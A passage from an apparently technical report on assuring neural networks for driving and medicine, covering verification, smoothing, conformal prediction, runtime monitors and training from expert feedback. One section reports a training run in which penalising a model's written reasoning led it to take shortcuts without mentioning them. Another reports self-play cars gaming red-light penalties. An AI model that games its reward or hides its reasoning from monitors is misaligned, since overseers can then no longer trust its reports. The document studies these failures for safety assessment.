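| Vision transformers for small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the class | 123 | 0 | 77 |
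| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't change the sign | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | Changing some or all pixels slightly doesn't change the class | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition's winning solver proved every property of the largest network but none of the 45 properties of the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundredth as large. In 36 of those cases the property was false, and the solver found a slightly altered sign that the network misclassified. SMIRK's detector, with 7.5 million parameters, is well within the range of sizes in the competition, but a driving model built on a language model typically has billions.

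Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 90% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 to each pixel, classified 84% correctly, and a solver could prove that 66% were both correct and stable. For changes of 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57% and 35%.

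Solvers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. But ACT was wrong ten times on other problems, so an assessor should be wary of that result. Rounding can also make tools disagree. In a set of 50 cruise-control problems, the winner proved 34 properties and refuted 16, while two other tools each refuted 17, including at least one that the winner had proved. No tool lost points for this, because the rules tolerate counterexamples that depend on tiny numerical differences.

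The runner-up, vibecheck, made no such errors, although a team at Stony Brook University built it in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude. A tool's origins are therefore weak evidence of whether its answers are correct, and an assessor would do better to ask for a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

### How hard verification is in general

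Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that violates a property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as 3-SAT, a logic problem that can be rewritten as a network. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Unless P equals NP, which remains an open question, no method is fast on every network.

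Researchers used to draw a stronger conclusion from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. For example, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used it to derive lower limits on how fast the running time must grow with the number of layers and inputs. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and others posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Those lower limits are therefore no longer supported. The refutation doesn't by itself provide a fast verifier, since the problem is still NP-complete. In any case, these results concern the worst possible network, and the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be far from the worst.

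### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it never looks inside them. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. This vote acts as a new, "smoothed" classifier. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability at least p_A, and every other answer has probability at most p_B. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

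R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the result of a vote that one class wins by a wide margin.

With noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius R is 0.125 × 4.652, or about 0.58. By the rule of three, if 300 noisy copies all produce the same answer, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. If 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius would rise only to about 1.0. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the picture harder to recognise.

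A radius of 0.58 is very small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1, which gives a distance of 1.73, three times the radius. If the change is spread evenly over an image of VGG16's input size, each value can move by less than half of one of the usual 255 brightness steps.

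A network's answer can also be wrong even if it stays the same under small changes to the input. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals from the metal markers in X-rays could receive robustness certificates for many images, because small changes to an image leave the marker in place.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about how often a model is right on new cases, by letting it give more than one answer. The developer takes n labelled cases that the model has not learned from and scores how badly the true answer fits the model's output, for example as one minus the probability the model gave it. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores run from smallest to largest. For each new case, the system returns every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. Then

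P(the true answer is in the returned set) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new case's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold. The argument works for any model, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. That assumption fails when the new case comes from a new scanner, or when the old cases are frames from one car journey, which resemble each other more than they resemble frames from tomorrow's journey.

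The guarantee is also an average, so it can hide a bad failure. If 1% of the people screened are ill, a system that answers "healthy" for everyone is right 99% of the time but misses everyone who is ill. Overall coverage of 90% could also mean 94% for nine-tenths of patients and 54% for a group that makes up the other tenth.

The remedy is to calibrate separately for each group, including the patients who are ill. The formula needs only 19 ill patients for 95% coverage of that group. That guarantee is an average over all the sets of 19 patients the developer might have drawn, but an assessor has to approve one system, calibrated on one set. To be 95% confident that this system covers at least 95% of ill patients, the developer needs 59 of them, about as many as the 60 in the earlier no-miss test. Conformal prediction therefore needs about as much data as ordinary statistical testing, but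 it also flags uncertain cases. When the system returns both "healthy" and "ill", the hospital can send the case to a doctor.

### The property nobody can write down

The main objection to proofs about perception networks is that nobody can define "pedestrian" or "tumour" in terms of pixels. A solver needs a precise set P, so researchers usually use the set of all images very close to a known photograph. SMIRK repeatedly failed to detect a construction worker in unfamiliar clothes. He was not a slightly altered version of anyone in the training data, so a proof about images close to the training photographs would not have covered him.

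Even tests designed to be more realistic remain far from real-world conditions. In one set of problems from the 2026 competition, an indoor robot's camera moves, and the winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. For the sentence classifiers in the table, the researchers converted rewordings of a sentence into points and drew the smallest box around them. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 violations may be harmless.

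Another approach uses a second network to define the set. In one group of problems, an image generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the solver checks whether another network estimates that distance correctly from the image. The winner proved 8 of these 21 properties and refuted 12. Such properties are closer to what an engineer wants to know, but a proof covers only the pictures the generator can draw, and someone still has to show that these include the views a camera would see on real roads.

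Even with meaningful inputs, engineers can write the wrong property. Katz and colleagues tested the rule that "carry on" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The rule failed for 35 networks, but the failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

Defenders of verification reply that developers should prove properties of the parts they can specify, such as the controller, the surrounding code or a simple fallback. I find this persuasive for modular systems.

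A controller that reads positions and speeds is often small, and an engineer can describe its inputs. For a network that steers a quadrotor drone, the winner proved stability in 68 of 80 regions and found violations in the other 12. The proof still relies on a simplified model of how the drone moves and on sensors that report its position correctly.

The reply helps less with an end-to-end driving model, which has no separate controller with such inputs. The developer of such a model can verify only what surrounds the network. Machine-written proofs advanced quickly in 2026, but they concern code, not learned behaviour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), for example, presents proofs for 123 software libraries.

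### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a model's inputs or outputs during use and can override or stop the model. Many monitors are out-of-distribution detectors, which look for inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to explain what can go wrong. A car built for Europe might encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its operating conditions, or a rare European sign, which is within them but may have too few examples in the training data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data covered well.

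A detector that compares inputs with the training data has a reasonable chance of noticing the Chinese sign or the rare one. It misses the sign that the model failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training data. It misses shortcuts for the same reason, since an X-ray from one of the pneumonia network's own training hospitals also resembles the training data.

Most detectors calculate a strangeness score, for example from the model's confidence or the input's distance from the training examples, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold chosen by the developer. Suppose a detector catches 95% of strange images, raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary ones, and one image in a thousand is strange. In a million images, it catches 950 strange ones and raises 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. A car that checks ten images a second would get a false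 alarm about every two seconds.

SMIRK's anomaly detector performed about as well. The published totals imply that it let through roughly 8% of the network's false detections and wrongly rejected about 5% of the real pedestrians within 80 metres. We can't calculate a miss rate for Tesla's visibility monitor from the crashes in which it failed, because nobody counted the times it worked.

A measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of strange input that the developer collected for the test. Safety depends on how often the monitor catches the inputs that the model gets wrong, and a monitor that catches 99% of odd images may catch a much smaller share of those. If the model and the monitor learned from the same data, they may well fail on the same inputs, as Butler and Finelli warned about separately written programs.

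Some monitors check the surroundings instead of the image. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe one for automated parking that uses light, rain, fog and speed to estimate how far to trust an object detector. They also used simulated drives to learn the safe limits. With the same light and fog, one rule puts a car at 50 km/h outside the limits, while another puts a car at 60 km/h in moderate rain inside them. This makes little physical sense, but the rules are written out, so an expert can see the problem.

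### A simple controller in reserve

A monitor is useful only if the system has a safe response to its alarms. In the simplex design (unrelated to the simplex algorithm), a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, verified one stands by. Before each step, a switching module checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if the complex one acted for one more step. If not, the simple controller takes over at once. The complex controller can be a network that nobody understands, because the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

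For a car, the simple controller might just brake. A car travelling at v metres per second, with a delay of t seconds before it brakes at b metres per second squared, needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2b)

to stop. At 16 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 8, that is 8 + 16 = 24 metres. If the switching module hands over before a stationary obstacle is closer than that, simple arithmetic proves that the car stops in time. On a wet road where braking falls to 4, the distance is 40 metres.

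The proof depends on the delay, the brakes, the road and above all the distance measurement. If the distance comes from the same camera network that missed the pedestrian, the module never switches. An independent sensor such as radar helps, as long as the network can't override it. In SMIRK, the radar can't trigger braking unless the network also identifies the object as a pedestrian. Pedestrians also move, and when the simulated one ran towards SMIRK's car, no fallback could have stopped the car in time. The module would have to limit the car's speed earlier, wherever someone might step out.

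The fallback also has to be safe. Braking is usually safe on an empty rural road, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new hazard, and one that stops for every false alarm is unusable. A monitor can also enforce written driving rules, such as staying stopped behind a school bus, but it has to recognise the bus first. Medical screening has an easier fallback, which is to refer doubtful cases to a doctor. That works only if there are enough doctors, and the Thai clinics used the model because they had too few.

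## Training with expert demonstrations and expert feedback

A runtime monitor is meant to catch a model's mistakes but doesn't change the model. Developers can also use experts in training so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The experts either demonstrate the task or judge the model's attempts at it. Either way, their involvement doesn't show how much the model learned from them, so the assessor needs other evidence of that.

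### How copying errors grow

In imitation learning, the developer records what an expert saw and did at each moment, then trains a network to predict the action from the observation. Errors compound once the network acts alone, because the recordings don't show how to recover from situations the expert never encountered.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the network disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps when it sees what the expert saw. The network's expected cost is then at most the expert's cost plus

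εT².

At ten decisions a second, T = 100 is ten seconds of driving. With ε = 0.001, the extra cost is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 if the network recovers from each mistake at once, but it can be as high as 0.001 × 100² = 10. It reaches 10 if the network makes all its mistakes on the first step and never recovers. An error rate of 10% on that step averages 0.1% over the 100 steps, but the network then gets all 100 steps wrong in 10% of runs. If the risk of a first mistake is the same at every step and the network never recovers, the extra cost is about 5. A test on the expert's recordings gives the same error rate in all three cases.

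DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the remedy Ross and colleagues propose. The developer trains a network on the expert's recordings and then lets the network do the task. The expert goes through the situations the network got itself into and gives the right action for each. The developer adds these answers to the data, trains a new network on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. The data then cover the network's own typical mistakes and how to recover from them. For the best network produced this way, the extra cost is at most

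uTε + a constant,

where ε is now the error rate in situations that the networks themselves reached. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the first term is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 instead of 10, and the constant doesn't grow with the length of the task.

That improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. A good driver can correct a slight drift within a second or two, so u is small. If one wrong action, such as pulling out in front of a lorry, can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for plain copying. The two values of ε may also differ, because the situations a half-trained network gets into are often harder than those the expert gets into.

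This kind of training also requires letting the half-trained network act. Ross and colleagues did so in two video games, where a crash does no harm. With a real machine, a person can stand by and take over. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained robots this way to drive forward and stop if someone jumped in the way, and to follow a person at a distance. Each task took no more than 15 minutes of training. The robots learned to copy what the person did after taking over and to avoid the action the person had interrupted. Test drivers' takeovers in cars provide the same kind of data, which can be valuable for training even though, as Zhao and colleagues argued, the trend in takeovers is no basis for a safety claim.

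Later theory is divided on how badly plain copying performs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task if training heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, the total payoff is bounded, and the expert's behaviour isn't too complex to learn. Under these conditions, correction by an expert has no general advantage over plain copying.

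That result suits tasks with a fixed set of actions, such as choosing the next word. A steering angle can take any value, so a network never matches the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in such tasks can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A deviation that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. The proof covers networks whose output is a smooth, fixed function of their input, and it holds even when the machine being controlled tends to damp out disturbances.

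There are ways to avoid this problem. In experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues, networks did better when they committed to several actions at a time, or when they chose among possible actions at random in a suitable way. They also proved that plain copying works well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends longer blocks of actions and more varied demonstrations. These worst-case results can't predict how often a particular car will fail, but they show that a low error rate on recorded driving doesn't guarantee a limit on the harm a model can do.

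### Copying the wrong cause

Causal confusion is a separate problem. One example is the model that keeps braking because the car is already slowing down. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the developer covers the dashboard, the network has to learn from the road.

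More information can therefore make a model worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two networks that differed only in whether they received the car's recent positions. The network that received them predicted the recorded driving better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The results varied so much that the collision figures alone would be weak evidence, but de Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect in the game Pong. When they displayed the previous action on the screen, the network predicted the demonstrations more accurately but played worse.

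"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding which subset to use. The developer either lets versions that use different subsets act and compares the results, or asks an expert about situations in which they disagree. The second option required far fewer expert answers than DAgger, because the answers only had to settle which inputs matter.

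Causal confusion remains a problem despite that solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes it as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Each known form has needed its own fix, and the only general remedy is to keep asking an expert during training, which is expensive. An assessor can look for causal confusion by editing one input, such as switching on the brake light in a recorded image, and checking whether the planned action changes.

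### Choosing what the model copies

A developer curating demonstrations first chooses whom to copy, and might keep only recordings of drivers who stop for school buses, or only diagnoses that several specialists have agreed on, as Krause and others did for retinal images. But very good drivers rarely drift out of their lane or brake too late, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from these mistakes. The theory of copying errors suggests that a model trained only on the smoothest driving may obey the rules but be unable to correct its own mistakes.

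Curation also means adding more examples of rare events. Waymo's public dataset for end-to-end driving models contains 4,021 short recordings of unusual events, such as animals on the road or a cyclist losing control. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the selection process on 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them, or 0.03% of the original distance. Such a collection is useful for training and finding faults, but it can't show how often a car would crash, because rare events are more common in it than on the road.

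When the logs don't contain an event, developers can stage it. Luo and colleagues did this with their hidden pedestrians, and the models' planned paths improved. The table shows how the models then drove in closed loop through 163 simulated scenes. A third model, LAW, is a driving network without a language model.

| Model | Outcome | Original | After training on staged scenes | After further closed-loop training |
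|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Hit the pedestrian | 36% | 75% | 12% |
| AutoVLA | Passed safely | 60% | 23% | 79% |
| ReCogDrive | Hit the pedestrian | 44% | 10% | 5% |
| ReCogDrive | Passed safely | 15% | 43% | 86% |
| LAW | Hit the pedestrian | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| LAW | Passed safely | 0% | 23% | 42% |

The same training that improved AutoVLA's planned paths doubled its collision rate. The collision rate fell only once training included closed-loop driving, as one would expect if errors compound. The original LAW had no collisions because it hardly moved, so a regulator who counted only collisions would have ranked it first. In a real car, the closed-loop version of ReCogDrive passed safely in two of five runs and the earlier version in four of five, but five runs each are too few to show which is safer.

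Luo and colleagues also tested whether the choice of staged scenes matters. When they staged more of the scenes that ReCogDrive still failed, its planned paths avoided 75% of hidden pedestrians, compared with 69% after the same amount of training on an even mix of scenes. A rule-based program gave the demonstrations, so the human expertise went into deciding which danger to stage and what counted as a correct response.

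### Turning judgements into a reward

People can often judge a performance that they couldn't give themselves, or wouldn't want to demonstrate, such as a near miss. Expert feedback uses this ability by having experts compare or score the model's outputs. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the experts' judgments, then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

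For comparisons, the usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives two clips of driving total rewards R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the verdicts as well as possible.

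A preference alone doesn't reveal its reason, so Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let people add that they had rejected a clip because it was unsafe. In a typical setting, an ordinary preference has a target of 0.75 and one based on safety has a target of 1. To fit a target of 0.75, the reward model must score the preferred clip about 1.1 points above the rejected one. A target of 1 pushes that gap as high as training allows, so the model learns to rate unsafe behaviour much lower. The comparisons used a learned simulator of a car-racing game, so showing people a crash didn't require a real one. Including the reasons improved the aspects of safety that people had named, but sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety. A racing game is very different from driving on a city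 street, but an assessor could read the recorded reasons.

### Waymo's rated driving paths

Waymo's dataset contains expert scores for driving on real roads. For each recording, raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision and choose three possible paths for the next five seconds. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more if a path has several faults.

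An assessor could object to this scoring scheme without testing any model. Under the written rules, an unsafe path with no other fault scores 8, the same as a legal, safe path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, so the unsafe path would pass. Raters may well be stricter in practice, but the rules don't require it.

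A model's path receives the score of the rated path it matches best, reduced if the match is only rough. Because no path scores below 4, the average can't show how bad the worst paths are. For example, a model gets a 4 if it turns right where every rated path turns left, or if it follows a path the raters gave a 1.

Some developers have used this score as a training reward. Poutine, which was trained on it, reached 7.99, while AutoVLA, which was trained on distance from the human driver's path, reached 7.56. A third model without such training reached 7.74. The models also differed in their data and in how they reasoned, so the reward explains only part of the gap. Poutine was tested on new scenes but scored with the same formula used in its training, so its result shows that it learned what the formula rewards, which may or may not be better driving. A version of AutoVLA avoided only 26%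 of the hidden pedestrians before retraining, so a fairly good average rating doesn't guarantee much about how a model handles a particular danger.

All of this scoring is open-loop, because realistic simulation of camera images would have cost too much. Xu and colleagues found that paths closer to the human driver's don't always get better ratings, which supports using raters. But they don't report how often two raters agreed when rating the same path, and an assessor would need that figure before relying on the scores.

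### How far physicians agree

Agreement is better documented in medicine. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical chatbots. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for the test's 5,000 conversations. A criterion might require the answer to tell the user to seek emergency care. Developers can use these criteria to test a model or to reward it during training.

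For a subset of the criteria, OpenAI had two to five physicians independently judge whether an answer met each one. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two people who did so at random would disagree in only about 35% of cases. On criteria about emergency referrals, where a wrong answer can be fatal, the physicians disagreed in 25.8% of cases.

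Choosing better physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. About 82% of the variation depended on the individual case. When a conversation left out context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were two and a half times as high, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers could reduce some disagreement by writing fuller cases, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the total.

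An AI model does most of the marking in HealthBench. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested one such grader, Gemma-4-31B, against physicians' verdicts. The grader scored 0.698 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues. The grader is as good as a physician at this task, but that standard is not very high. Scores also depend on the grader, so the choice of grader could decide which models meet a regulator's pass mark. Gemma gave one model 6.9 points more than OpenAI's own grader had on the full test and 11.6 more on the hardest questions, but 6.4 fewer on the criteria that physicians had agreed on.

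Disagreement among experts affects training as well as testing. If half the experts prefer one answer and half the other, the reward model learns to score the two equally, even if one group noticed a danger the other missed.

### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, is the best-known warning about expert demonstrations in medicine. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center trained it. In 2018 the health news site STAT, citing internal IBM documents, reported that they had relied largely on hypothetical cases they devised rather than real patients' records. It also reported that the system had given "unsafe and incorrect" advice. In one test case, the system recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely. The hospital said the patient was hypothetical.

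The specialists were among the best in their field, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the failure. Invented cases contain only the complications their writers thought of, and the answers reflect how one hospital treats patients. Nobody could check the answers against patient outcomes, because the cases didn't involve real patients. Comparing the system's advice with the same specialists' opinions would mostly have measured how well it had copied them.

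Watson is far less capable than current language models, so its failure is little evidence of how often they make mistakes. But the weakness in the evidence is still common. HealthBench's conversations are also largely artificial, and its criteria measure physicians' opinions of an answer rather than the outcomes for people who followed it.

### Learning to please the scorer

A model trained to maximize a score learns whatever raises the score. If the experts can't see a fault, or the reward model hasn't learned to penalize it, training can make the fault more common.

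Google reported an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the penalty worked much better than it had. Google cites this run to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

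The same thing could happen with feedback from doctors or driving experts, although the penalty didn't come from them. Poutine and AutoVLA also generate written reasoning before planning a path. If raters marked down explanations that mentioned a risky move, the model could learn to omit the move from its explanation and still make it. Raters should therefore judge what the car does, and a developer who wants to use the explanations as evidence should keep them out of the training score.

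### Driving without human examples

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models can do without demonstrations. Copies of a network learned by driving among each other in simulation for 1.6 billion kilometres, with no human driving data. The network beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. But the network received other road users' positions directly from the simulator, so this figure excludes errors made by cameras and perception networks.

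People still wrote the reward for the self-play driving system. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu and lists its reward terms, most of them modelled on the original's. The network is rewarded for reaching the next point on its route, keeping to its lane and keeping moving, and penalised for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration. Because self-play replaces demonstrations with objectives that people write, it isn't data-only training.

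The car broke traffic rules that the objectives didn't fully cover. The simulator marked a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had gone round the line by using the oncoming lane. The map didn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so the team set no penalty for failing to stop. The car generally stopped only if another vehicle was coming, and in 14% of 117 stop-sign violations its failure to stop caused a dangerous situation.

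Sisask and colleagues' best scores on three sets of test routes were between 23 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for the original network. This doesn't refute the original result, because their networks were about a tenth of the size, had not trained on the test maps, and lost many points because the test defined running a red light differently. But the original network committed very few red-light violations with what seems to have been a similar reward, and they couldn't explain why. An assessor therefore can't infer a network's behaviour from its reward, even when the reward is fully written down.

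Human data may still help self-driving cars fit in with people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that networks trained only to maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found that, with 100 training maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate of at-fault collisions in simulation from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Training on 1,000 maps with no human driving lowered the rate to 5.8%, so variety of roads mattered more than demonstrations for avoiding collisions. The better argument for human examples is that they may make the car's actions easier for other drivers to predict, which collision rates don't measure.

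### What guidance adds to a safety case

Expert guidance can clearly improve a model's behaviour. Expert corrections in situations the model itself gets into address a weakness that more recordings of good driving would not fix, and staged scenes teach responses that ordinary logs don't contain. But this guidance doesn't count directly as evidence in a safety case. The improvement has to appear in tests of the finished model, and the amount of testing needed is the same whether the model learned from experts or from raw recordings.

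Guidance also provides evidence of what the developer intended, and a data-only model mostly lacks such evidence. An assessor can compare a rubric, a points scheme or a list of staged dangers with the safety requirements. An assessor can find the flaw in Waymo's scoring rules by reading them, but nobody could find a similar flaw by looking through millions of miles of steering data. In the AMLAS method, such documents would support the claims about requirements and data. They don't support the claim that the trained model meets the requirements, because a network can learn something other than what its teachers meant, as the car in the oncoming lane did.

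If the experts who trained a model also judge it, or the same rubric is used both as the training reward and as the test, a good result may show only that training worked as designed. The remedy is to have other experts write new criteria, hidden from the developers, and to check the verdicts against outcomes such as collisions or confirmed diagnoses wherever possible.

Training an end-to-end driving model on expert demonstrations and feedback does not yet justify testing it less. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor who is more confident beforehand that a car meets its safety goal needs far fewer test miles. Expert training could justify such confidence only if earlier models trained in the same way had usually turned out to be safe, and end-to-end driving models are too new to have that record.

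## Building in written rules and expert-defined features

Demonstrations and feedback leave the experts' knowledge in the model's parameters, where an assessor can't read it. Experts can also write their knowledge down, either as a list of features the model has to use or as a rule, such as one that a car must stay stopped behind a school bus with flashing red lights. How much this helps an assessor depends on where the developer puts the rule.

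A developer can put this rule in the training objective, so that the model loses points in simulation whenever it passes such a bus. The rule then influences the model's parameters but is no longer a separate part, and the model may learn to avoid the penalty without following the rule. The self-play cars, for example, avoided red-light penalties by using the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues also found that these cars relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

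The rule can instead be built into the model's structure. One part of the network must output "school bus, lights flashing", and the planner receives information about the road only through such outputs. An assessor can then test these outputs separately. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) applies this idea to an aircraft on a runway. The network must store the aircraft's sideways offset and its heading as separate internal values, and a simple linear model calculates the answer from them. A tester checks that only one internal value predicts each quantity, and that none of them reveals irrelevant details such as the time of day.

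In an outer layer, the rule is separate code, often part of a runtime monitor, that rejects any proposed path past the bus. An engineer can still read the rule and test it on its own.

### A following distance with a proof

The best-known set of driving rules for an outer layer is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) tried to turn the legal duty of care into mathematics. Under the five rules of RSS, a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, and it must take care where visibility is poor and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but they don't guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded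 by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst, which is that the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_r, while the front car brakes as hard as b_f. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

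Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b_r and b_f. With both cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the distance is 9 + 0.09 + 117.05 − 56.25, or about 70 metres, which is a gap of 2.3 seconds.

When the distance becomes too short, the rear car must respond within ρ and brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again or it stops. If the rear car brakes more gently than the front car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so the proof only has to cover those two moments. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for cars in the same lane with a theorem prover and produced code to which the proof also applies.

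The proof doesn't determine which values to use. If the rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance falls from 70 metres to 31. If the front car might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it rises to 81. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would give 126 metres, which is too far for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the balance between safety and usefulness as culturally sensitive. It adds that the rule about poor visibility needs similar assumptions, such as how fast a pedestrian might come out from behind a truck.

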